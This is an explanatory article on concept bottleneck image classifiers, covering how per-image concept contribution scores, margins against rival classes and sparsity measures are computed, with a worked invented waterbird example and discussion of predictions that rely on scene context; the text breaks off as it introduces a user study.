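# Local explanations in concept bottleneck models: contribution scores and errors caused by scene context

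## What is a concept bottleneck model, and what is a local explanation?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first scores an image on a fixed list of named concepts, such as "webbed feet" or "indoors", and then computes a class from those scores alone. The scores are called the bottleneck because all the information used to compute the class passes through them. An ordinary neural network also turns an image into a long list of numbers before it outputs a class, but those numbers have no names, so it is hard to tell from them why the network labelled a photograph "bedroom".

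The design got its name and present form from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), by Koh, Nguyen and colleagues. Systems in 2009 already recognised faces and animals through human-chosen attributes, but they lost ground when end-to-end networks, which predict labels directly from pixels, became more accurate. Koh and colleagues showed that a modern network could include a concept layer and stay roughly competitive. Research on CBMs has grown rapidly since then. *What's in the Bottle?* (2026), by Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, surveyed more than 100 works on CBMs, including two from 2020, 11 from 2023 and 50 from 2025. More than 80% deal only with images, and the rest extend to text, tables, video and time series.

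### The two stages

Knab and colleagues use the example of a photograph of a living room. The first stage, usually a large neural network, receives the photograph and outputs a number for each concept on the list, perhaps 0.8 for "indoor" and 0.6 for "brightness". These numbers are called concept activations. Many models keep them between 0 (absent) and 1 (present), though others allow any value, including negative ones. The second stage receives only the activations and outputs "living room".

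Suppose an image contains no bed, but the first stage gives "bed" an activation of 0.8 and the second stage outputs "bedroom". A person who reads the activations can notice the error, set the value to 0 and recompute the output, which changes to "living room". Researchers call this manual correction an intervention, and it needs no retraining. It also helps locate the fault, because a wrong class can come from a wrong activation or from a second stage that combines correct activations badly, and a person can check the two separately.

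In the notation of Koh and colleagues, a function g maps the image x to the activations, ĉ = g(x), and a function f maps the activations to the prediction, ŷ = f(ĉ). They build a concept bottleneck model by taking an existing network, resizing one of its layers to have one neuron per concept, and adding a penalty during training whenever a neuron's output differs from the label for its concept.

The second stage is usually a linear layer, by far the most common choice in the works that Knab and colleagues surveyed. Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer to identify birds, but a small three-layer network to grade knee X-rays. A linear layer has one fixed number, the class weight, for each pair of concept and class. To score a class, it multiplies each activation by the matching weight and adds up the results, plus a constant. The total is the class's logit, and the model predicts the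 class with the largest logit.

A sum is useful as the second stage because a person can see how much each concept contributed to the result. If the second stage were a deep network, a person could see that "bed" and "indoor" were active but not which of them had determined the prediction. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, add the practical benefit that an expert who finds something counter-intuitive in a simple predictor can edit it. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, also make the second stage sparse, meaning that most of its weights are exactly zero. Their models keep 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class, even when there are thousands of concepts.

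A linear layer cannot express a rule like "a bed counts for less if there is also a sofa", because each concept adds its amount regardless of the others. More flexible predictors can, and may classify better, but they are harder to interpret. Even with a linear layer, only the second stage is easy to interpret. Everything before the concept layer remains "mostly a black box", as Oikarinen and colleagues put it, so an activation may not track what its name describes.

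### Where the concepts come from

Building a concept bottleneck model requires choosing a list of concepts and connecting each concept's name to patterns in images. Knab and colleagues call these two tasks semantics and grounding. Most methods choose the names first and then learn to detect the concepts, but a few discover patterns first and then look for names for them.

The original method relies on human labels. Koh and colleagues used 112 yes-or-no attributes for birds, such as wing colour and beak shape, and ten clinical variables for knees, which radiologists had graded on X-rays. Because the bird labels were noisy, they took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were labelled "black wings", every crow got that label. This reduces the noise, but the label then describes the species rather than the photograph, so a crow whose wings are out of sight still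 counts as black-winged. The concept bottleneck models misclassified about 24% of test birds when the first stage was trained on the concept labels alone and about 20% when both stages were trained together, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. Their concept predictions were wrong only about 3% of the time.

Labelling every training image with concepts is expensive, and few datasets come with these labels. Yuksekgonul and colleagues instead start from a trained network and learn the concepts from a separate labelled dataset. The network turns each image into an embedding, the list of numbers just before its final layer. To learn "stripes", for example, they compute the embeddings of 50 pairs of images with and without stripes and fit a flat boundary between the two groups. The direction perpendicular to that boundary is the concept's direction v (a "concept activation vector"). A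 new image's activation for "stripes" is how far its embedding e extends along v, measured as (e · v) / ‖v‖². Only the final linear layer then needs training.

How well this works depends on whether the borrowed list suits the task. A skin-lesion classifier using eight dermatological concepts scored 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original network, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, dropped from 70% to 52% with a list of 170 everyday concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suspect that this list was too coarse to separate the finer classes.

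Both of these methods need labelled examples of each concept. CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, removed that need. It is a vision-language model, made up of an image network and a text network that output vectors in a shared space. Training on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet moved the vectors of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart, so CLIP can score any phrase against any image by the angle between their vectors. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues replaced their learned directions with CLIP's text vectors and drew a longer list of concepts from a public knowledge graph, the CIFAR-100 figure rose to 60%. They warn that CLIP is less reliable on specialist terms, such as the "blue whitish veils" that dermatologists look for.

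Oikarinen and colleagues automated the list too. For their Label-free CBM, they prompted GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, to list the most important features for recognising each class, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They then filtered out phrases that were too long, too similar to one another or too close to the name of a class (a concept "lemon" would explain the class "lemon" by repeating it). They trained a concept layer on top of an existing network so that each neuron's activations across the training images followed CLIP's scores for its phrase, and dropped neurons that didn't match the scores closely enough. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark of everyday objects, this left 4,505 concepts, and the model reached 72% accuracy, compared with 76% for the unmodified network.

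The second question asks for context concepts, which describe the surroundings or an accompanying object rather than the object being classified. So when such a model uses the scene around an object, the scene may be in its vocabulary because its designers asked for it. Their bird model is an exception because they built its concept list from the first question alone.

A language model can also propose concepts that the image network cannot detect. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) therefore finds the concepts first and names them afterwards. Its model, DN-CBM, uses a sparse autoencoder to find concepts in CLIP's image embeddings. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of vectors and rebuilds each embedding as a weighted sum of them, with a penalty that keeps most of the weights at zero. Because only a few vectors are active for any one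 image, a single vector often corresponds to something a person can recognise, though training does not guarantee this.

Rao and colleagues name the dictionary vectors last, giving each one the word whose CLIP text vector is closest to it among the 20,000 most frequent English words. In one of their examples, the entries named "colorful", "spheres" and "fence" respond strongly to a photograph, and the linear layer outputs "ball pit". They use the same concept layer for every dataset and change only the linear layer on top. Their model reached 72.9% accuracy on ImageNet, close to a linear classifier on CLIP's raw embeddings (73.3%) and well above a Label-free CBM built on the same embeddings (67.5%).

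| Source of concepts | Who or what supplies the names | What ties a name to images |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels (Koh and colleagues) | Experts and annotators | Labels on the training images |
| Post-hoc CBM (Yuksekgonul and colleagues) | An existing labelled dataset, or a knowledge graph | Directions fitted to example images, or CLIP's text vectors |
| Label-free CBM (Oikarinen and colleagues) | GPT-3 | CLIP's scores for each phrase |
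| DN-CBM (Rao and colleagues) | The closest common English word | Features that a sparse autoencoder finds in CLIP's embeddings |

Recent work relies heavily on CLIP and on language models, according to Knab and colleagues. This has made CBMs easy to build on large datasets. It also means that, for the methods in the last two rows of the table, nobody has to look at a training image and confirm that it contains the concept.

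### Local and global explanations

A local explanation lists the concepts with the largest contribution scores for one image. A concept's contribution score is its activation multiplied by its weight for the class. A global explanation summarises which concepts matter for a class across many images.

Rao and colleagues show the difference with two photographs of junkyards from a dataset of scenes. In both, "corrosion" contributes most to the prediction. The second-largest contribution comes from "car" in one and "tractor" in the other, matching what each photograph shows, whereas a summary of the class would combine the two.

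For a global explanation, Oikarinen and colleagues plot the weights for each class. "Orange" and "Lemon" both have strong links to a citrus-fruit concept, while orange colours raise the score for "Orange" and yellow colours raise the score for "Lemon". Rao and colleagues instead average the contributions over all the images of a class. The two methods can disagree, because a concept with a large weight that almost never activates will stand out in the plot of weights but hardly appear in the averages. Local explanations are more useful than either for investigating a particular mistake, because the concept that pushed one photograph into the wrong class may matter very little to that class in general.

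Heatmaps are probably the most familiar explanations of image classifiers. They colour each region of a picture by its influence on the output. Rao and colleagues contrast heatmaps, which show where in the picture the classifier responded, with concept explanations, which try to show what it responded to. If a heatmap of a gull standing in shallow water highlights the area around its legs, the viewer has to guess whether the classifier responded to the feet or to the water. A CBM would list "webbed feet" and "water" separately, each with its own score, but would not mark where in the picture either score came from.

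Oikarinen and colleagues also object that popular methods for scoring pixels, such as LIME and SHAP, can be inaccurate because they fit a simple approximation to the network's behaviour near one input. The contributions in a linear CBM are the actual terms of the sum that produced the logit. This is an advantage when explaining the step from concepts to class, but the contributions don't explain how the concepts got their activations.

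### The datasets

Four collections of images recur in this research.

- CUB, from Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), contains 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird, with 312 yes-or-no attributes for each image. Some of its photographs also appear in ImageNet, so a network that trained on ImageNet may already have met part of the test set.
- ImageNet, the basis of the competition that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, covers objects and animals. The usual version has 1,000 classes and 1.28 million training images.
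- Places365 consists of scenes, such as junkyards and snowy mountains, so here the surroundings are the thing to be classified.
- Waterbirds is an artificial set that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of CUB photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or forest, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds.

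In the Waterbirds training images, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. The link between bird and background is a spurious correlation, which means it holds in most of the training data but does not define the class. It does not hold in the test images, where each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. An ordinary network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on this set had an average accuracy of 97.3%, weighted to match the training mix, but only 60% on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. Rao and colleagues test their CBM on Waterbirds-100, a harsher version in which every waterbird in the training images is on water and every landbird is on land.

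## How is a concept's contribution to one prediction calculated?

In symbols, the logit that a linear second stage computes for class i is

zᵢ = bᵢ + Wᵢ₁a₁ + Wᵢ₂a₂ + … + Wᵢₖaₖ

Here bᵢ is a constant called the bias, aⱼ is the activation of concept j, and Wᵢⱼ is its weight for class i. The contribution score of concept j is its term in the sum, Wᵢⱼaⱼ. Oikarinen and colleagues calculate the score this way for their Label-free CBM. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) applies the same formula to a model that learns its concepts from an object detector's output.

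The contributions and the bias add up exactly to the logit. Setting aⱼ to 0 lowers zᵢ by the concept's contribution, Wᵢⱼaⱼ, whatever values the other concepts have. The formula does not define what an activation of 0 means, and the scores depend considerably on that meaning.

### Standardised activations and "NOT" concepts

Raw activations have no common scale. CLIP's similarity scores for a given concept may run only from about 0.1 to 0.3 across a whole dataset, as Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, point out, so a person who sees a score of 0.2 can't tell whether it is high or low. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore standardise each concept. If rⱼ is the raw activation, and μⱼ and σⱼ are its mean and standard deviation over the training images, the standardised activation is

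aⱼ = (rⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ

Across the training set, every concept now has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An activation of 1.5 is one and a half standard deviations above the concept's average, and a negative activation is below it.

Negative activations make the signs harder to read. A concept with a positive weight lowers the logit when its activation is below average. A concept with a negative weight raises the logit when its activation is below average, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. In other words, if a feature counts against a class, having less of it than usual counts in favour. Oikarinen and colleagues mark concepts with negative activations as "NOT" in their charts. For a photograph of a red-headed woodpecker, "a red head" contributes most, and "NOT a rosy breast" also raises the score. (In their diagrams of class weights, they put "NOT" in front of concepts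 with negative weights, so the same label means something different there.)

"NOT" is a slightly misleading label for a below-average activation. If a yes-or-no concept is present in half of the training images, its absence gives a standardised activation of −1. If it is present in only one image in a thousand, its absence is close to the average and gives an activation of about −0.03. The absence of a common concept can therefore contribute substantially to a prediction, while the absence of a rare one contributes almost nothing unless its class weight is very large.

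Srivastava and colleagues criticize the Label-free CBM for often explaining its decisions through negative concepts, which they consider less informative. The criticism is fair when an explanation mostly lists features the bird lacks. But a missing feature can distinguish two similar species, so removing every "NOT" entry from the chart would sometimes remove the deciding evidence.

Activations can also be negative without standardising. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, trained four models on CUB and found that two of them often gave positive relevance to concepts that the first stage had predicted as absent. They don't settle on a cause, but the sign rule suggests one. They trained two of the models jointly in the same way, one with a sigmoid (a function that squeezes each activation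 into the range from 0 to 1) and one without, and only the one without showed the pattern. Without a sigmoid, an absent concept's activation can be well below 0, and a negative weight then turns it into positive evidence. A sigmoid keeps that activation near 0, so the concept contributes almost nothing.

### An invented bird model

The following example uses an invented model with two classes, three concepts, standardised activations and no bias term. Image A shows a waterbird on a lake.

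| Concept | Activation in image A | Waterbird weight | Contribution to Waterbird | Landbird weight | Contribution to Landbird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webbed feet | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.35 | −0.7 | −1.05 |
| Perching claws | −0.5 | −0.6 | 0.30 | 0.8 | −0.40 |
| Open water | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.96 | −0.6 | −0.72 |
| Logit | | | 2.61 | | −2.17 |

The model predicts "Waterbird", and its local explanation lists webbed feet (1.35), open water (0.96) and NOT perching claws (0.30). The contribution of open water, a context concept, depends only on its activation and weight, so it would add the same 0.96 to the Waterbird score for a landbird photographed in front of equally prominent water.

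### The average image as a baseline

Multiplying a weight by an activation implicitly compares the input with an alternative in which the feature equals 0, as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*. More generally, any method that splits a prediction into a sum of parts needs a reference point, and different reference points give different parts (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*).

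Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. They write the model in two versions, coding male as 0 in one and as 1 in the other, and explain the prediction for the same man. Gender contributes nothing in one version and −10 in the other when the reference is 0, although both versions make identical predictions. Gender contributes the same amount in both when the reference is the average person. The same problem could arise in CBMs if one designer included the concept "indoors" and another included "outdoors".

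Standardising avoids this problem, because 0 now means the training average. It also ties the contribution score to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Applied to a model, the rule works like this:

1. Start from a baseline input, here a list of average activations.
2. Replace some of the baseline values with the image's real ones, then add concept j's real value and record how much the output changes.
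3. Repeat for every possible set of other concepts already in place, and take a weighted average of the changes.

In a general model, the change depends on which concepts are already in place, and the number of possible sets of concepts doubles with each added concept. In a linear model, the change is always the same, so no averaging is needed. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the result as βⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ), the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. A standardised concept has a mean of 0, so its score is Wᵢⱼaⱼ. The score is the same on the raw scale, where the coefficient is Wᵢⱼ/σⱼ and the distance is rⱼ − μⱼ.

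Because the contribution scores match Shapley values, the scores for a class add up to the difference between this image's logit and the average logit, and a concept whose weight is zero always gets a score of zero. For standardised activations, the average logit is the bias.

Another version of the Shapley value, the conditional version, lacks the second property. It fills in missing features with the values expected given the known ones. The version that matches Wᵢⱼaⱼ, which Sarpong and Commey call interventional, fills them in without regard to the known ones. The two agree only when the features are independent, and concepts in photographs rarely are. Suppose the weight of open water for Waterbird were 0, and its activation had a correlation of 0.5 with that of webbed feet. The contribution score of open water would then be 0. If we leave perching claws aside and assume normally distributed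 activations, the conditional version would still give open water a contribution of 0.27 in image A, because knowing that there is water raises the expected score for webbed feet.

The contribution score is the better choice for finding out which concepts the final layer relies on, because crediting an unused concept would make the model look dependent on the scene when it isn't. The score still covers only the final layer. If the first stage partly uses the water to detect webbed feet, that influence appears under "webbed feet".

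The "average image" is also a list of average activations, which may not match any possible photograph. Chen and colleagues note the same oddity in their example, where averaging a yes-or-no gender variable gives a value nobody has.

### Comparing the predicted class with a rival

A chart of the contributions to one class can mislead even when every number in it is correct. The model turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which for two classes is

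P(Waterbird) = exp(z_W) / (exp(z_W) + exp(z_L))

Adding the same amount to both logits multiplies every term in this fraction by the same factor, which cancels out, so the probability depends only on the difference between the logits. For image A, the difference is 2.61 − (−2.17) = 4.78, which gives "Waterbird" a probability of about 99.2%.

Subtracting 0.8 from both weights for open water changes the Waterbird weight from 0.8 to 0 and the Landbird weight from −0.6 to −1.4. Both logits in image A drop by 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, to 1.65 and −3.13, so the difference is still 4.78. The difference also stays the same for every other image, because the two logits always shift by the same amount. The altered model therefore gives the same probabilities as the original, but open water's contribution to Waterbird in image A has dropped from 0.96 to 0. Someone who looked only at the Waterbird chart would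 conclude that open water has no effect on the prediction.

The margin contribution avoids this. It is a concept's contribution to the predicted class minus its contribution to a rival class:

margin contribution of j = (W_predicted,ⱼ − W_rival,ⱼ) × aⱼ

| Concept | Margin contribution, original weights | Margin contribution, altered weights |
|---|---|---|
| Webbed feet | 1.35 − (−1.05) = 2.40 | 2.40 |
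| Perching claws | 0.30 − (−0.40) = 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Open water | 0.96 − (−0.72) = 1.68 | 0 − (−1.68) = 1.68 |
| Total | 4.78 | 4.78 |

The total is the logarithm of the odds of Waterbird against Landbird, so each margin contribution multiplies those odds by the exponential of the contribution. Open water's contribution of 1.68 multiplies them by exp(1.68), or about 5.4, compared with an image that has an average amount of water.

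With more than two classes, a person has to choose the rival class. A natural choice is the class with the second-largest logit for a close decision, or the true class for an incorrect prediction. The margin contributions depend on the rival, since the evidence that separates a gull from a sparrow doesn't separate it from a tern.

*Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that gave a photograph of an electric ray a logit of 1.97 for "stingray" and 1.65 for "electric ray". The paper lists the largest contributions to each class, and three concepts appear in both lists. For each of these three, subtracting its contribution to one class from its contribution to the other gives the margin.

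| Concept | Contribution to "stingray" | Contribution to "electric ray" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue/green dots | 1.77 | 0.59 | 1.18 |
| Blue dotted ray skin | 1.67 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Dotted ray skin | −0.93 | 0.62 | −1.56 |

In the chart for "stingray", "dotted ray skin" is a distant third behind the two blue concepts, but it has the largest margin of the three, and that margin favours the correct class. The blue skin's margin is less than half of its contribution in the chart because it supports both classes.

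### How much freedom sparsity leaves

The shift in the open-water weights was arbitrary, and a real training procedure would not be indifferent to it. Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM both add an elastic-net penalty to the training loss:

penalty = λ × [ α × (sum of absolute weights) + (1 − α) × ½ × (sum of squared weights) ]

The first part pushes weights to exactly zero, and the second discourages large ones. Oikarinen and colleagues set α to 0.99, so the first part dominates. Adding the same amount to all of one concept's weights leaves the classification loss unchanged but usually changes the penalty, so training favours one of these sets of weights over the others.

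In the two-class bird model, the first part of the penalty on the open-water weights is the same before and after the shift, because their absolute values add up to 1.4 both times (0.8 + 0.6 before and 0 + 1.4 after). Only the small squared part differs. The squared weights add up to 1.00 before the shift and 1.96 after it, so the original weights have the lower penalty.

The penalty is much more effective with many classes. Suppose a concept has nonzero weights for 10 of 200 bird species. Subtracting 0.8 from all 200 weights would turn 190 zeros into −0.8, adding 152 to the sum of absolute weights, while reducing the other ten's share by at most 8. Training will therefore almost never produce the shifted weights. In a large sparse model, zero is the typical class's weight for a concept, so a single-class chart shows how the predicted class differs from the typical one.

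Margins are still useful. In the Label-free CBM, "Orange" and "Lemon" share a citrus-fruit concept, and no sparsity penalty will prevent that concept from potentially topping the chart for an orange without helping to explain why the model didn't choose "Lemon".

### Counting the concepts behind a class

Sparsity also determines whether people can understand the explanation. Oikarinen and colleagues trained a dense version of their model, without the sparsity penalty. Its accuracy rose from 72.0% to 74.1% on ImageNet and from 43.7% to 48.3% on Places365, and stayed about the same on CUB. For one photograph of a poodle, however, the ten largest contributions included "a ram", "a marshmallow" and "a person in a lab coat", and nearly all of the logit of 25.29 came from the "Sum of 4512 other features". This explanation is useless even though every contribution is exact.

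To compare models on this point, Srivastava and colleagues define the number of effective concepts (NEC) as the average number of nonzero weights per class:

NEC = (number of nonzero weights in W) / (number of classes)

The usual Label-free CBM has 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class, so its NEC is about 30. Srivastava and colleagues recommend an NEC of 5, so that a person can inspect every concept behind a class. To reach that target, they start with a very strong penalty, relax it step by step until the NEC is close to 5, and then remove the smallest remaining weights. On ImageNet, with the same underlying network, VLG-CBM reached 73.2% accuracy at an NEC of 5, and the Label-free CBM reached 60.3%. Averaged over six NEC settings from 5 to 30, their accuracies were 74.0% and 67.9%, so VLG-CBM lost very little accuracy by using fewer concepts.

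They also intend a low NEC to limit leakage, the class information that activations carry beyond what the concept names mean, but the evidence for this is mixed. They built a control model whose concept layer consists of random numbers. On ImageNet, its accuracy averaged 62.0% over the six settings but was only 41.5% at an NEC of 5, which suggests that a tight limit does make meaningless concepts less useful. On CUB, though, a short explanation could evidently still be built on meaningless concepts. The underlying network had already trained on the bird species, and the random layer reached 68.9% at an NEC of 5, well above the Label-free CBM's 53.5%.

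NEC is an average, so individual classes can use many more concepts than the NEC value. It counts weights, not contributions, so it includes a concept even if that concept rarely activates. The arbitrary shift can also change NEC. The invented bird model has an NEC of 3 with its original weights and 2.5 with the altered ones, although both versions make the same predictions.

### Other ways to build the sum

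Models that differ in how they calculate activations also differ in what their contributions mean, even when the charts look alike.

In DN-CBM, the model that Rao and colleagues build on a sparse autoencoder, activations are zero or positive and there is no bias, so the contributions alone add up to the logit. The reference point is an image in which no concept activates. An undetected concept therefore contributes exactly zero, and there are no "NOT" concepts. For example, the absence of perching claws could never count in favour of "Waterbird". Negative contributions still occur, but only when an active concept has a negative weight. A concept that activates strongly in almost every image can make a large contribution in all of them, whereas standardising would have reduced that contribution to nearly zero.

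Rao and colleagues measure sparsity per image by counting how many concepts it takes to reach 90% of the logit. They find that using fewer concepts lowers accuracy, but that very few concepts per decision are enough with only a small loss. For image A, the count would be three, because webbed feet and open water together reach only 2.31 of 2.61, or 89%. With the altered weights it would be two, so this measure also depends on the arbitrary shift.

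Schrodi and colleagues make the set of active concepts depend on the image. Their model discovers its concepts in a trained network, without names, and people label them afterwards by looking at example images. A gate then subtracts a learned offset from each concept's similarity to the image and replaces negative results with zero:

gated activation = max(0, similarity − offset)

A penalty on the gate's output keeps most concepts at zero. On ImageNet, the model used an average of 21 of its 3,000 concepts per image and reached 79.0% accuracy, compared with 79.6% without the gate and its accompanying training changes. The same paper reports that a Label-free CBM uses 4,238 of its 4,521 concepts. This is compatible with 25 to 35 weights per class, because the count covers all classes together and different classes use different concepts.

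Schrodi and colleagues calculate a concept's contribution by multiplying its weight by its similarity without first subtracting the offset, whereas the logit uses the gated activation. With a weight of 2, a similarity of 1.2 and an offset of 0.5 (invented numbers), the concept adds 1.4 to the logit, but the formula gives 2.4. These scores need not add up to the logit, so the margins for the electric ray are approximate. Multiplying the weight by the gated activation would make the sum exact.

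The Hoeffding CBM of Bénard and colleagues gives up linearity and keeps the addition. It replaces each product Wᵢⱼaⱼ with a curve:

zᵢ = bᵢ + fᵢ₁(a₁) + fᵢ₂(a₂) + … + fᵢₖ(aₖ)

The curves come from an ensemble of decision trees, which an algorithm separates into one function per concept. The theory also allows functions of two or more concepts, but the classification experiments don't use them. The activations are CLIP scores, rescaled so that the lowest value in the training data is 0 and the highest is 1. Bénard and colleagues shift each curve so that its height is 0 at an activation of 0. A concept's contribution is the height of its curve at its activation, and the logit is the sum of these heights and the constant.

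Most of the Hoeffding CBM's plotted curves are flat at first, change sharply around a threshold and then level off. A straight line fits that shape badly, which is probably why the Hoeffding CBM does so well when it may use only a few concepts. On ImageNet, its accuracy was 55% at an NEC of 3, compared with 28% for a sparse linear model on the same concepts. At an NEC of 10, the gap was smaller, with 67% for the Hoeffding CBM and 62% for the linear model. The linear model was slightly better at an NEC of 5 and 10 on CUB, which has only about 30 images per species. A drawback of the curves is that a single number no longer describes how a concept affects a class, so a person has to look at a plot.

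| Model | Activations | Contribution | An activation of 0 means | Do the contributions and bias equal the logit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM, VLG-CBM | Standardised, either sign | Weight × activation | The training average | Yes |
| DN-CBM | Zero or positive | Weight × activation | Concept not active | Yes, with no bias |
| Schrodi and colleagues | Gated, zero or positive | Weight × similarity before the gate | Concept switched off | Not necessarily |
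| Hoeffding CBM | From 0 to 1 | Height of a curve | The lowest training score | Yes |

### What the usual charts leave out

Most papers present a local explanation as a bar chart of the five or ten largest contributions. Oikarinen and colleagues rank by absolute value, so strong evidence against the predicted class also appears. Ranking by signed value would show only the evidence in favour, making the decision look more one-sided than it was.

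A list of the five largest contributions also omits the rest, which can make up most of the sum. Srivastava and colleagues tested the effect of a similar cut on CUB by keeping only the five largest weights for each class and counting how many predictions changed. This changed 49% of predictions for a Label-free CBM, and 81% and 98% for LaBo and LM4CV, two other models that take their concepts from a language model. It changed 0.12% for VLG-CBM, which they had trained at an NEC of 5. The test is indirect, because a local explanation picks the five largest contributions for one image, while the experiment kept the five largest weights for a whole class. VLG-CBM's result was also nearly guaranteed, since it had few other weights to remove. Still, a model clearly depends on more than five concepts per class if half of its predictions change without the smaller weights. An easy remedy is to add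 a bar for the sum of the remaining contributions, which shows readers when the listed concepts are only a small part of the total.

Furby and colleagues rescale the contributions into percentages. For one correctly classified Baltimore oriole, 38 concepts contributed, and the top three were white upperparts (6.04%), a yellow primary colour (5.83%) and a multi-coloured tail (5.39%). These three account for only about 17% of the total, so the percentages show how evenly the evidence was spread, which a list of the top concepts would not.

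Rescaling the contributions to sum to one removes information about their overall size. The contributions in image A become 52%, 37% and 11%, but these percentages would be the same if every contribution were ten times smaller and the model were close to undecided. Percentages are also hard to interpret when the contributions have mixed signs. In the electric ray photograph, the three shared concepts would account for 90%, 85% and −47% of the "stingray" logit, and such percentages grow without limit as a logit approaches zero. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values keeps the percentages in bounds, but they are then no longer shares of the logit.

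A waterfall plot keeps the original units. It starts at the constant and draws each contribution as a step up or down until it reaches the logit. Bénard and colleagues add to the plot the range of values each contribution takes in the training data. For a satellite image of a highway, "natural and organic growth patterns" lowers the highway logit by 4.70, and the range shows that this concept can lower it by about 9 in other images.

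They also replace the arbitrary cut-off at five with a logical criterion, the prime implicant. This is a set of concepts that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other concepts take, and that loses this guarantee if any concept is removed. For the highway image, four of the seven concepts guarantee the prediction, including "on-ramps and off-ramps" and "markings and lanes for traffic". The growth patterns are not among the four, despite their large negative contribution.

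The criterion works for linear models too. Suppose activations in the invented bird model can range from −2 to 2. With webbed feet and open water fixed at their values in image A, the margin is 2.40 + 1.68 = 4.08. The worst possible value for perching claws lowers it by 2.80 to 1.28, so the prediction is still "Waterbird". Webbed feet and perching claws are also sufficient, since the worst possible value for open water leaves a margin of 2.40 + 0.70 − 2.80 = 0.30. Image A therefore has two prime implicants, one with open water and one without it. Although open water has the second-largest contribution in the chart, the model would have predicted "Waterbird" at any level of water within that range.

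## What do the scores show when the prediction is right, and do people find them convincing?

The Label-free CBM's explanation for the red-headed woodpecker is easy to accept. Anyone can find the red head in the picture, and the species is named after it. The missing rosy breast is harder to point to, but it helps rule out birds that have one.

DN-CBM's explanations are usually looser. For one of the two junkyards, the list includes "corrosion" and "car", but also "abandoned", which describes the whole place, and "toaster", apparently because of the corroded surfaces. For a glacier, the top concepts include "alps" and "everest". Rao and colleagues take such place names as a sign that the model's predictions depend partly on what a scene looks like.

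They sort the concepts into objects in the scene, similar-looking features, higher-level concepts and associations. The table below merges the last two groups and adds a column for concepts that seem unrelated to the photograph. The model classified all six images correctly.

| Class | Visible in the photograph | Look-alikes | Associations | Apparent mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junkyard | corrosion, car | toaster | abandoned | |
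| Glacier | | | alps, everest | |
| Trench | mud, forest | rocks, pathway | infantry | |
| Football field | stadium, crowd | | nfl, soccer | districts |
| Academic gown | black | suits | universities, graduating, commencement | |
| Brass memorial plaque | | | funeral, statue, award | truth |

Some of these placements are debatable. The football field photograph shows American football, so "soccer" could also count as a mistake. Rao and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate the two sports, perhaps because both are called "football". An odd word can also be a poor name for something the model detected correctly. Byrman et al. (2025) found in *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models* that many of DN-CBM's active concepts don't match their names.

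"Districts" and "truth" were both among the top contributions to a correct prediction, whatever they respond to. The right class can still score highest when a few terms are irrelevant, and those terms can even help. A correct prediction is therefore weak evidence that any particular concept was right.

DN-CBM's explanations also sometimes repeat the class name. "Cliffs" is a top concept for the class "cliff", and "harbor" for "harbor", because Rao and colleagues did not filter class names out of their vocabulary.

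### Right answers that rest on the surroundings

For a correctly classified photograph of a crosswalk, Rao and colleagues report contribution scores of +1.26 for "street", +0.75 for "intersection", +0.70 for "chinatown" and +0.48 for "sunlight". None of these concepts describes the crossing. "Chinatown" and "sunlight" together contribute 1.18, nearly as much as "street", although a crosswalk can exist without either. Sunlight is common in outdoor scenes, so its contribution might largely cancel out in a comparison with another outdoor class, but a chart for a single class can't show whether it does.

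Using the street to recognise a crosswalk is reasonable because a crosswalk is a kind of scene. Relying on context is more of a concern for an academic gown, which is an object. The model responded to the context concepts "universities", "graduating" and "commencement". According to Rao and colleagues, the first reflects the location in the background of the photograph, and the other two relate to the event. The model also responded to the gown's colour and its resemblance to a suit, but a gown on a hanger in a shop would probably lose much of the support that came from the ceremony.

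In the invented bird model, a correct prediction can rest entirely on the scene rather than the bird. Suppose the feet of the bird in image A are under the water, and the activations for webbed feet and perching claws are both 0, the training average. Open water then contributes the entire margin of 1.68, and the model still predicts "Waterbird" with a probability of 84%.

This case counts as correct when accuracy is measured, just like the original one, so someone who reads explanations only for the model's errors will never see it. In a test set where waterbirds nearly always appear on water, there may be many such cases and very few errors that reveal them.

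### Which explanations people prefer

Published examples don't show how good a model's explanations usually are, since the people who built the model often choose them. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore ran a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They took 350 random ImageNet images that four models had all classified correctly, so that only the explanations differed. They compared the Label-free CBM with each of the other three:

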